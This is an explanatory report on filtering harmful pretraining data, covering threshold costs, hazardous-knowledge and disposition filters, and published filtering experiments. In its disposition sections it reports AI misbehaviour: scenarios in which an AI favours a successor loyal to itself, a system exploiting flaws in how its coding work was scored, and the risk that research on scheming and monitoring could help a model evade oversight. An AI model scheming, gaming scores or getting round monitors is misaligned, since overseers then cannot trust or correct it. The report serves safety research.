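# Setting pretraining harm filters for hazardous knowledge and for harmful dispositions

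## How a harm filter decides what to remove

Pretraining data filtering removes unwanted text from the documents a language model will learn from, before training begins. Developers filter for quality, dropping spam and duplicates, and many also filter for harm. A harm filter scores each document for harmfulness and removes those that score above a threshold. Some harm filters target hazardous knowledge, meaning specific facts and methods that would help someone cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon. Others target text that may give a model a bad disposition, such as a tendency to produce abuse, deceive or seek power. All of these filters make mistakes, and raising the threshold lets more harmful text through while lowering it removes more harmless text. Whether the two targets call for the same threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

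Most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). But when O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked at what developers had published about it, in *Deep Ignorance*, they found no precise account of what anyone had removed, or how. A recent example is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which mentions filtering out personal data and "not safe for work" content. Beam's developers plan to tailor detection to individual harms later, which would mean choosing a setting for each harm.

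### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge, varied body of text, mostly from the web. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that models get most of their knowledge and capabilities at this stage, while the assistant's identity and values usually come later.

Midtraining, also called annealing, is the last part of pretraining. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the data shift at this point from general web text to a smaller, better selected mixture rich in code, science and reasoning, and the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model's parameters) falls quickly towards zero. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them.

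The training stages differ greatly in size. For the open model family Olmo 3, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to get the model used to long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts about 45 billion tokens of post-training, less than 1% of the total. A harm filter works on the other 99%. People can read only a tiny fraction of that text, so a machine has to sort it.

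### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A keyword list is fast and takes the least compute to run, but it cannot distinguish a weapons manual from a hospital leaflet if both contain the word "pathogen". A classifier, usually a small language model trained on labelled examples, takes more compute but accounts for context, and it gives each document a score, often between 0 and 1. O'Brien and colleagues used the two in sequence. Documents with fewer than two listed terms went straight into the training data, and the rest, under a tenth of the total, went to a classifier. The classifier could therefore keep a harmless document that the keywords had flagged, but it could not remove a harmful one that they had missed.

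In a hypothetical example to illustrate the terms, a classifier gives each of 1,000 documents one of five scores, and 50 of the documents are harmful.

| Score | Documents | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| 0.05 | 120 | 6 | 114 |
| 0.0026 | 780 | 2 | 778 |

Set the threshold at 0.5 and the filter removes the top two groups, 40 documents in all. Thirty of them are harmful. The other 20 harmful documents stay in the data, and each of those is a miss (statisticians say false negative). The ten harmless documents that went out with the harmful ones are over-removals, or false positives. Recall is the share of the harmful documents that the filter removes, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of the removed documents that really are harmful, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The threshold together with the recall and precision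 that result from it is the filter's operating point. The same classifier offers several:

| Threshold | Removed | Misses | Over-removals | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 32 | 2 | 36% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 8 | 58 | 84% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 220 | 2 | 172 | 96% | 22% |

Further down the table, the filter removes more harmless documents for each extra harmful one it catches. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches 12 more harmful documents and removes 48 more harmless ones, a ratio of four to one. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 removes 19 harmless documents for each extra harmful one.

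Rathi and Radford saw the same tradeoff in trained models. They used medical text as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, varied the threshold so that the filter removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on what was left. Heavier filtering made the models worse at medicine relative to everything else, but it also made them somewhat worse at everything else. A better classifier improves this tradeoff, as theirs did by removing single tokens instead of whole documents, but developers still have to choose a threshold.

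### The price of each error

That takes a judgement about costs. Let p be the probability that a given document is harmful. If the developer keeps it, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. If the developer removes it, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an over-removal. Removal is the better choice when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of an over-removal).

Multiply out the right-hand side, collect the terms in p, and the condition becomes

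p > (cost of an over-removal) ÷ (cost of a miss + cost of an over-removal).

The right-hand side is the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard source for this rule. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms: if a miss does r times as much harm as an over-removal, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + r). A developer who cannot quantify either harm may still be able to say that one is about ten times the other.

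If a miss and a false positive are equally bad, r is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, so the filter removes whatever is more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold drops to 1 ÷ 100, or 0.01. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an opposite case, where a false positive is four times as bad as a miss and the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8.

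The invented documents illustrate this. If a miss and a wrongful removal count equally, the total is the number of errors, which is 34, 30, 66 and 174 at the four operating points, so the threshold of 0.5 is best. If each miss counts 99 times as much as a wrongful removal, the totals become 3,170, 1,990, 850 and 370, and the lowest threshold is best, even though 172 of the 220 documents it removes are harmless. Removing all 1,000 documents would be worse, with a total of 950. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because a rare fraud would cost it much more than an annoyed customer.

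As a shortcut, developers often pick the threshold with the highest F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. Rathi and Radford did this for their main experiments. This method ignores how serious each kind of error is, so in the invented table it selects 0.5 whether a miss would be a nuisance or a catastrophe.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule rests on two assumptions that real filters don't fully meet. One is that the scores are true probabilities, so that one in five documents scoring 0.2 should be harmful, as in the invented table. Silva Filho and colleagues call such a classifier well calibrated, and warn that many learning methods produce overconfident classifiers.

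The evidence on harm classifiers is discouraging. Minder and colleagues ran an existing classifier with six severity levels over a large pretraining corpus, then had a much stronger model re-grade 975 of the documents at the top level. The stronger model confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign; typical false alarms were safety data sheets, source code and lists of piracy keywords. Severity levels are not probabilities, but reading the top level as "almost certainly harmful" would have been badly wrong. The researchers still kept a low cut-off, which was sensible under the cost rule. Their main method added a short comment to a flagged document and left it in the data, so a false alarm did little harm.

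Guard models, the classifiers that screen users' prompts and a model's replies, have a milder form of the problem. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (*Safety Reconstructed*, 2026) measured the average gap between how confident such a model is and how often it is right. The gap was about 14 percentage points for an established guard model and about 9 for their own. An error of that size may matter little near a threshold of 0.5, but it could make the decision unreliable near 0.01, where the rule requires telling a 1% chance from a 3% chance.

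Some miscalibration comes from how people build training sets. Harmful text is scarce, so a classifier often learns from a set with a much higher share of it than the web has. Elkan proves a formula for correcting the score when harmful documents look the same in the training set and the corpus, and harmless ones do too. For example, if half the training examples are harmful but only 5% of the corpus is, a score of 0.9 is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those by the corpus odds of 5 to 95 gives 9 to 19, a probability of 0.32, so a document that looked almost certainly harmful is probably harmless.

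A developer can correct miscalibrated scores by hand-labelling a sample and fitting a curve from raw scores to the observed frequency of harmful documents. If the classifier at least ranks documents in the right order, the developer can instead try many thresholds on the labelled sample and keep the one whose errors do the least harm overall, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes. But the sample has to resemble the real corpus. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the classifier that scored best on artificial documents made their filter worse when they added it as a second step on real pretraining text.

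Misses are also much harder to count than over-removals. A reviewer can check precision by reading a sample of what the filter removed, but checking recall requires searching what it kept. At the 0.01 threshold in the invented table, 2 of the 780 documents kept are harmful, and a reviewer who read 100 of the 780 at random would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit covered only flagged documents, so it could not measure what the classifier had let through below the cut-off.

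We can infer little from a published threshold about how bad its authors thought a miss was. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.0105 for text related to biological weapons, and Chen and colleagues used 0.939 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers differ, and neither team derived its threshold by comparing how bad the two kinds of error are. The thresholds therefore shouldn't be read literally, as meaning that a miss is 94 times as bad as an over-removal in the first case and that an over-removal is 15 times as bad as a miss in the second.

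The other assumption is that damage adds up document by document, so that ten missed documents do ten times the damage of one. This is doubtful for knowledge. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) compared a model's accuracy on trivia questions with the number of pretraining documents relevant to each. For the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, accuracy rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000, so any single document contributed little. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) finds that a model learns a fact only if the fact appears in the data above a threshold frequency, which depends on the model's size.

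If a laboratory method appears in 100 documents and a model learns it only after seeing ten of them, a filter with 85% recall leaves 15 documents and the model learns the method. A filter with 95% recall leaves five, which is too few. Raising recall to 99% would then remove more good text with no further benefit. It also matters whether the missed documents cluster, because fifty on one topic may be harmful even if fifty spread across fifty topics would not be. A classifier that fails to recognize a particular topic will produce such a cluster. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that actively suppresses a subject, but its experiments leave open how much such missed subdomains matter.

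Over-removals have a similar problem, since losing one chemistry page out of thousands does almost no harm, while losing all of them does a great deal. Errors on documents of the same kind can also differ in severity. Missing a working protocol is worse than missing a news story about one, and Elkan allows the loss from an error to vary from case to case, as the loss from a card fraud varies with the sum. A document's topic is also an imperfect guide to its effect. Rathi and Radford note that some text may strengthen a capability without containing any of the knowledge that the classifier is meant to detect.

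The rule still works if a miss is measured by the damage from one more missed document, given everything else the filter has let through. But that damage depends on whether the filter targets hazardous knowledge or harmful dispositions, on the model's size and on how good the filter already is, and no one has measured it well for either target.

Hazardous knowledge and dispositions should therefore be compared by r, the number of over-removals that would be as bad as one miss. The two filters use different classifiers, so they will need different cut-off numbers in any case, but two operating points make sense only if r differs. Even if r does differ, the filters may still remove the same documents. In the invented corpus, no document scores between 0.0026 and 0.05, so every value of r from about 20 to about 390 removes the same 220 documents. Real corpora have fewer such gaps, but estimates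 of r are also very rough. Does r differ enough between the two targets to call for two thresholds?

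## The difference between hazardous knowledge and a harmful disposition

Tests for hazardous knowledge measure whether a model's answers are correct, while tests for a harmful disposition measure how often the model does things such as insulting people, going along with harmful requests or deceiving, regardless of what it knows.

The European Union makes nearly the same distinction in its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The code lists model capabilities and model propensities as separate sources of risk. The capabilities include those relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The propensities, meaning a model's "inclinations or tendencies", include discriminatory bias, lawlessness and power-seeking. Deception is on both lists, since a model may be able to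 deceive without being inclined to. Capability is broader than knowledge, though. It also includes long-term planning, and it is hard to say which documents a developer would delete to remove that ability.

The harm a model does depends on both its abilities and its disposition. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes propensities as how often and why AI systems use capabilities that undermine human control. A model with a bad disposition may do little damage if it has little ability, and a knowledgeable model may still help an attacker who tricks or retrains it, even if its disposition is good.

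### The hypothesis

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this difference explains why filtering works in some cases and fails in others. Their own filter had kept models ignorant of weapons-relevant biology. But Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied toxic and otherwise harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues read both papers as finding that, after safety training, filtered models sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones. The proposed explanation was that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

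O'Brien and colleagues apply that explanation only to propensities. A model can be abusive or attempt a harmful request without precise knowledge, so removing the worst examples won't reliably prevent either, and may make the model worse at noticing what it is doing. They suggest that knowledge is different because it is "precise in nature and arises only from a small subset of training documents", so a model trained without those documents can't learn it elsewhere.

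If they are right, a miss in a disposition filter does less damage, because the model would probably have picked up the behaviour anyway, and heavy removal does more damage, because some of the ugly text was useful. Both effects lower r in the threshold rule for dispositions, which argues for a higher threshold.

O'Brien and colleagues call this speculation, and they fitted it to results they already had. Besides their targets, the studies differ in model size, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, and in their filters and attacks. O'Brien and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions to measure their models' knowledge, whereas the teams studying toxic text measured how models behaved.

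The closest to a like-for-like comparison is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model as its baseline. A second model, trained without most text about AI, chose misaligned actions less often than the baseline, though adding documents about well-behaved AIs helped far more. Filtering can therefore reduce at least one harmful disposition, which the hypothesis does not predict.

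The half of the hypothesis about knowledge has a theoretical weakness. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) treats training as a channel that carries information from the data to the model's parameters. Suppose a developer draws safe text S and harmful text H independently of each other, and a filter then removes all of H. The trained parameters Θ depend only on S, so

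I(H; Θ) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The parameters reveal nothing about the particular documents that the filter removed. They may still reveal a good deal about the subject, because safe text can support a harmful task too. A model that has read every ordinary microbiology textbook may be able to work out part of what the missing papers contained. The proof gives no idea how often this happens. It also assumes that safe and harmful text are independent, which is doubtful in a real corpus, where harmless reviews summarize dangerous papers.

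### Four tests

Whether a given behaviour is more like knowledge or more like a disposition depends on the answers to four questions.

Some harmful behaviours depend on particular facts, and others need almost none. One question in the biology benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used asks which mutations turned up consistently in experiments on bird flu. A model can't answer it through general intelligence alone; it has to have read a report of the experiments. An insult takes only common words and a target. Many harms fall in between, from scam emails, which need few facts, to working malware, which needs quite a lot.

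*Could the model infer it from ordinary text?* Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases quoted occasionally in English documents. A filter that judges whole documents could have removed those phrases only by discarding a lot of English. Relatedly, Singapore AISI notes that some harmful tasks break down into steps that are each harmless. The answer also changes as models improve. Rathi and Radford, whose largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, warn that much more capable models might learn a dangerous capability from the few samples a filter misses.

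Weapons knowledge usually leads to harm only through a malicious user. The EU code describes the risk largely as lowering the barriers for malicious actors, though it also mentions accidents, and it says that loss of control may emerge from a model's own misalignment. According to a summary by IISD, a policy institute, the International AI Safety Report similarly puts biological and chemical risks under malicious use and possible loss of control under malfunctions. Toxic speech can arise with or without a malicious user. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an early study of abusive output, found that further pretraining made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that prompts could still draw it out. A developer can at least try to refuse or block a malicious user, but harm that the model causes unprompted can reach anyone.

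*Does seeing bad examples also teach the model to recognize them?* For toxic speech it seems to. Li and colleagues found that models detected toxic text better the more of it they had read, and they offer a geometric explanation. A model represents each concept as a direction in a space that has fewer dimensions than there are concepts, so the directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

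E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j,

where v(i) is the unit vector for concept i. If the data contain little toxic text, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity then damages those too. With more examples, toxicity gets a cleaner direction of its own, which developers can suppress with less collateral damage.

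Recognizing a subject absent from a model's training data is easier. Rathi and Radford explain that a model trained without medical text can learn to refuse medical questions because the words are unfamiliar. This doesn't work for toxicity, because most words in an abusive sentence also appear in innocent ones. Even for medicine, the method is crude. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could separate medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it hard to make it refuse only the dangerous ones.

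### Three kinds of disposition

Toxic speech, meaning abuse, slurs and threats, fits the hypothesis best. Producing it requires no specialized knowledge, the language it uses is common on the web, and examples of it help a model learn to recognize it.

Compliance with harmful requests always involves a user, and it does harm only if the model can do what the user asks. O'Brien and colleagues write of "attempted compliance", a term that allows for a model that tries and fails. When Rathi and Radford put health questions to models trained without medical text, one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". A model that understands medicine this poorly would be little help to a poisoner, even if it were willing. For requests that call for hazardous facts, then, a knowledge filter can limit the harm even if the disposition to comply remains. For harassment or simple fraud, there may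 be no scarce facts to remove, so the developer has to change the disposition itself. Maini and colleagues did this by having a model turn web pages with the two worst safety scores into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why.

Misaligned conduct includes deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Tice and colleagues test for it with 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model chooses between building a successor loyal to its developers' goals and one loyal to the model's own. They define a model's alignment prior as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that it draws from when acting as a particular persona, such as an AI assistant.

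Some researchers suspect that text about AI shifts a model's prior about how AI assistants behave. A model trained on many descriptions of AIs deceiving people may come to predict that an AI assistant deceives people, and then behave accordingly, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. With toxic speech, the worry is that a model copies examples of the behaviour, but here a description could be enough. On this theory, a sober warning about deceptive AI could do harm even though it contains no deception, as could a villain's monologue. A filter against misaligned conduct would therefore have to look at what a document says about AI, and a classifier for abusive language would not help.

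The hypothesis less clearly covers dispositions such as deception and power-seeking. O'Brien and colleagues give toxicity, attempted compliance and "aligning with a particular set of principles" as examples of propensities. Deception and power-seeking arguably fit the last example, but the results that prompted the hypothesis came from toxic and generally harmful text.

### Hard cases

Many documents could teach a model both facts and tendencies. The table applies the four tests to five such documents. The answers are judgements, since few rest on direct measurement.

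| Document | What a model might learn | Needs particular facts? | Available from ordinary text? | Needs a malicious user? | Helps recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology paper | Methods and results | Yes | In part | Usually | A little |
| Racist forum thread | Abuse | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Novel about a rebellious AI | To expect AIs to rebel | No | In part | No | Possibly |
| Research paper on how models cheat | Tricks, and to expect AIs to cheat | For specific tricks | In part | No | Yes |
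| Insecure code | Security flaws, and perhaps a broader bad disposition | For specific flaws | Yes | For attacks on software | Yes |

The virology paper is plainly a matter of knowledge, but it is hard to decide whether that knowledge is hazardous because, as Singapore AISI points out, some laboratory protocols serve both benign and harmful experiments. Developers of AI models that learn from genetic data have the same problem. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu says there is "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks", and that some developers make their best guess and leave viral data out. The tests can show that a virology paper belongs under the knowledge filter, but the people who label that filter's training examples still have to decide how dangerous the paper is.

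A racist forum thread contains few facts worth keeping, but a model can learn from it how people express contempt, including through jokes and coded terms that a list of slurs would miss. Other text about racism has historical value. Maini and colleagues rewrite such text to keep its information and explain why it is sensitive. For example, they turn a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a child and a parent. The portion they print omits the town, the year and the number of victims. That loss may be acceptable if the aim is to shape a disposition. But rewriting is a poor remedy for hazardous knowledge, because a version that preserved the facts would also preserve the hazard.

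The novel about a rebellious AI need not contain any accurate facts. A model could learn about betrayal and ambition from history or other fiction, so the novel adds only that the traitor is an AI. Tice and colleagues' filter targeted this sort of text, including negative mentions of fictional machines such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But the documents they *added* to improve behaviour often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and then rejects it. A novel in which the AI is tempted but resists may resemble those documents more than it resembles stories about HAL, and a keyword filter could easily remove it anyway.

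A research paper on how models cheat belongs in both categories, because it may describe a specific exploit, which is knowledge, and it also portrays AI systems as cheats. Text about how developers monitor models is also knowledge that a model with a harmful disposition could use. Removing papers on cheating would not remove the incentive to cheat, though. Singapore AISI describes a system that looked for and exploited flaws in how its programming work was scored, and says this kind of behaviour can emerge when a system optimizes too rigidly for a score. A model under that pressure could discover some tricks on its own.

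Insecure code is the hardest case because it looks nothing like the disposition it may produce. Tice and colleagues discuss emergent misalignment, in which a model that otherwise behaves well becomes broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe data, most famously code with security holes. A classifier looking for deceit or abuse would find neither in such code. It is less clear whether a pretraining filter should remove it. Emergent misalignment appeared when researchers trained a finished model on a concentrated set of bad examples, whereas in pretraining such examples are scattered among billions of other documents. Much ordinary code is also insecure by accident, and a model that has never seen a security flaw may be bad at finding and fixing one.

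### Proposals to filter for misalignment

Two teams that filtered for hazardous knowledge have proposed removing other material too. After their experiment on weapons text, Chen and colleagues suggested also removing AI research papers that describe effective strategies for misbehaviour, such as scheming, sabotage and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They would also remove documents that encourage such behaviour. They think this might make models both less capable of misbehaving and less inclined to do so, but their hypothesis gives much more reason to expect the loss of capability than the change in inclination.

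Rathi and Radford describe how a developer could filter for vague character traits, cut back stories that may make misalignment self-fulfilling, or remove material on alignment and evaluation that would help a model scheme. They write that their results "likely extend to these domains".

Rathi and Radford's experiments concerned medical knowledge, so this is an extrapolation, and it is more plausible for some of the approaches than for others. Material that would help a model scheme is technical and fairly specialized, much like medicine, so under the hypothesis removing it should work about as well. O'Brien and colleagues give the most reason to doubt that filtering would work for character traits. Rathi and Radford's account of why toxicity is hard to recognize also gives reason for doubt, because a filtered model will have seen nearly all the words already in other contexts. Tice and colleagues'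 result suggests that removing the stories may help somewhat, but they found adding data more effective. They suggest that in some cases the best course may be to add good examples, put natural discussion of misalignment into context, and filter only selected harmful content.

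## Filters against weapons-relevant knowledge

Most published experiments on filtering out hazardous knowledge concern biology or medicine. None of them tests a model on real weapons instructions, because a public test on building a biological weapon would help people trying to build one. Researchers use a harmless substitute instead, so their results apply to weapons knowledge only to the extent that the substitute resembles it.

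### WMDP

The usual substitute is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The first version had 4,157 questions, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public release. Academics and consultants wrote the questions from scenarios of how someone might prepare an attack, at a cost of more than $200,000.

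Li, Pan and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is textbook biology, and the highest is working instructions for a weapon, such as a recipe for smallpox. The questions in their WMDP benchmark come from the middle level, which includes expert virology and laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses. They removed questions that were sensitive or subject to US export controls. The remaining questions should cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or part of the dangerous knowledge, so a model that answers them badly probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too.

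A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into the steps of an attack. *Beam Model Technical Report*, which uses the chemistry questions, adds that a forced choice among four answers does not show whether a model would give dangerous help in conversation.

A model can also get some of the questions right without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, where random guessing scores 25%. They also showed three other models the answer options without the questions, and each model still got at least half right. They dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right this way, which left 868 for a stricter multiple-choice test. In a second test, they hid the options and counted a question as correct if the model gave the right answer a higher probability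 than each of the three wrong ones.

### Keywords, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. To build their keyword list, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on WMDP's biology topics. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in papers on those topics and the rest in general biology. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "phlebovirus" and "viral assembly".

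On held-out labelled scientific papers, the list had 98% recall and 58% precision. When web documents were added to the test, recall stayed at 98% but precision fell to 44%.

The list probably performed worse on the web than either figure suggests. The keywords had already flagged every web document in the test, so none could count as a miss. The 98% therefore reflects performance on scientific papers and on lectures, articles and exams that a model had adapted from them. It is weak evidence of how well the list would catch a blog post that describes the same methods in plain words.

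Keyword precision was also much lower than 44% on web text. The team had a large language model label about 75,000 web documents that the keywords had flagged. By the team's counts, the model judged only 11% to be on target, even though it was told to count borderline cases as hits.

The classifier that checks flagged documents reads long ones in pieces, and the filter removes the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

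Keywords alone removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents, which include more science. Adding the classifier at a threshold of 0.0105 lowered the midtraining figure to 4.96%. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 2.02% of midtraining documents and 0.94% of pretraining documents. Only 11% of the web documents that matched keywords were weapons-relevant, which is a little under 1% of all web documents and close to the share removed at the 0.5 threshold.

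O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter to limit misses, and their main experiments used keywords alone or the 0.0105 threshold. At 0.0105, the classifier removed documents such as a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19 and a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave. The team still found little general damage, as these scores show (all in per cent; guessing gives 25 on the two biology tests).

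| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Biology, stricter multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

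All four filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden. On the multiple-choice test, their margin over chance was between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's. When the team gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two points and the gap remained, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the lower scores.

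The apparent gains in general ability come mostly from one noisy test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. Averaged over the other three tests, every filtered model scores within a point of the unfiltered one. But the team replaced the data they removed by training for slightly more than one pass through the filtered data. In the version that used the classifier only in midtraining, they also added documents that the keywords had flagged but the classifier had cleared. A developer with less spare scientific text might lose more general ability.

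The four filtered models differ little. When pretraining data was filtered by keywords alone, dropping the classifier from midtraining as well nearly doubled the number of midtraining documents removed. The multiple-choice score rose by 1.4 points and the hidden-options score fell by 2.3. On tests of this length, chance in which questions are included can shift a score by about 1.5 points, so the additional over-removal reduced the model's hazardous knowledge only slightly, if at all.

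A higher threshold might have worked just as well. O'Brien and colleagues trained and released a model filtered at 0.5 but did not test it. Testing it would have shown whether it mattered that the higher threshold spared two or three documents in five in midtraining.

Two features of the experiment probably favour the filter. The papers that supplied the keywords and the classifier's training data include some of the sources for WMDP's questions, so the filter matches the test unusually well. The unfiltered model was also fairly weak, scoring 53% on the full set of biology questions, while *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78% and 86% for recent open-weight models. All of these scores describe models before any attack. Further training or a supplied document can restore removed knowledge, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering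 in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that this took fairly few resources for the protein language models it tested.

### A single classifier with a high threshold

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out pretraining data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and got a smaller effect. With the filter's threshold at 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because accuracy above random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss on any harmless test, including chemistry and biology questions.

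By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 42% to 46% of the lead on the full set of biology questions. The comparison is loose because the two teams tested different subjects and Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with.

Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier. They had no labelled documents for testing, so they generated some. A language model without safety training produced the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions, and another produced the harmless ones by answering ordinary science questions. The best classifier on this test was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what counts as harmful. Its F1 score was 0.96. A much smaller model that the team had trained on labelled examples came second with 0.94.

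The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the small one scanned everything and the large one served as a second step. The model trained on the data filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked best. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that harm may be easier to learn from examples than from written rules.

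The two classifiers' scores have no common scale, so the thresholds of 0.939 and 0.0105 don't show which team was more cautious. Raising every score from Chen and colleagues' classifier to the 72nd power, for example, would keep the documents in the same order and change the threshold from 0.939 to about 0.011, and the filter would still remove exactly the same text.

The two classifiers also do different jobs. One scores every document in the corpus for four kinds of weapon, while the other scores only documents with biological keywords and uses the score of each document's worst passage. The share of documents removed is a better basis for comparison, ideally with recall and precision on a sample of the real corpus, but neither team measured recall on its real corpus.

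### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole article, even if the article is about a water-saving greenhouse and mentions salmonella only once. Rathi and Radford avoid that choice by classifying each token. In one version of their method, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them.

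Token filtering and document filtering were compared using the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. Across a range of thresholds, for the same increase in loss on medical papers, token filtering caused a smaller increase in loss on biology papers. This was true even though the token classifier had a lower F1 score (0.89) than the document classifier (0.94). The scores aren't directly comparable because one counts correctly labeled tokens and the other counts documents. A document classifier can label every document correctly and still make the filter remove a lot of harmless text within those documents.

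*DETER* reports a comparison less favorable to token filtering. In its largest models, of about a billion parameters, token filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical exam questions by 3.04 and on biology answers by 1.01, while document filtering raised them by 1.27 and 0.44. With both filters, the increase for medicine was about three times the increase for biology. But *DETER* tested each filter at only one setting, so it doesn't show whether a document filter that suppressed medicine as much as the token filter did would have hurt biology more. Rathi and Radford's comparison across thresholds suggests that it would.

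Rathi and Radford also found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They measure this as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the compute, the slowdown is 10. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token filtering with placeholders.

The second figure may overstate the difference because they measured it by loss, which token filtering directly interferes with. They therefore gave the largest models medical exams as well. Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two of the exams, while their general scores stayed about the same. On free-form health questions, graded by another language model, the token-filtered models' answers were about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a milder effect.

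The slowdown from filtering can grow with model size even when the gap in knowledge does not. In *DETER*, document filtering raised the loss on medical answers by between 1.24 and 1.39 at every size from 113 million to about a billion parameters, with no upward trend. Larger models need much more computation for each further improvement, so closing the same gap in loss takes a larger multiple of computation.

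Over-removal could also make a model harder to control, which knowledge tests don't detect. Rathi and Radford checked this by training their largest models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests, then testing them on new examples of both. Models trained with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused hardly any more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

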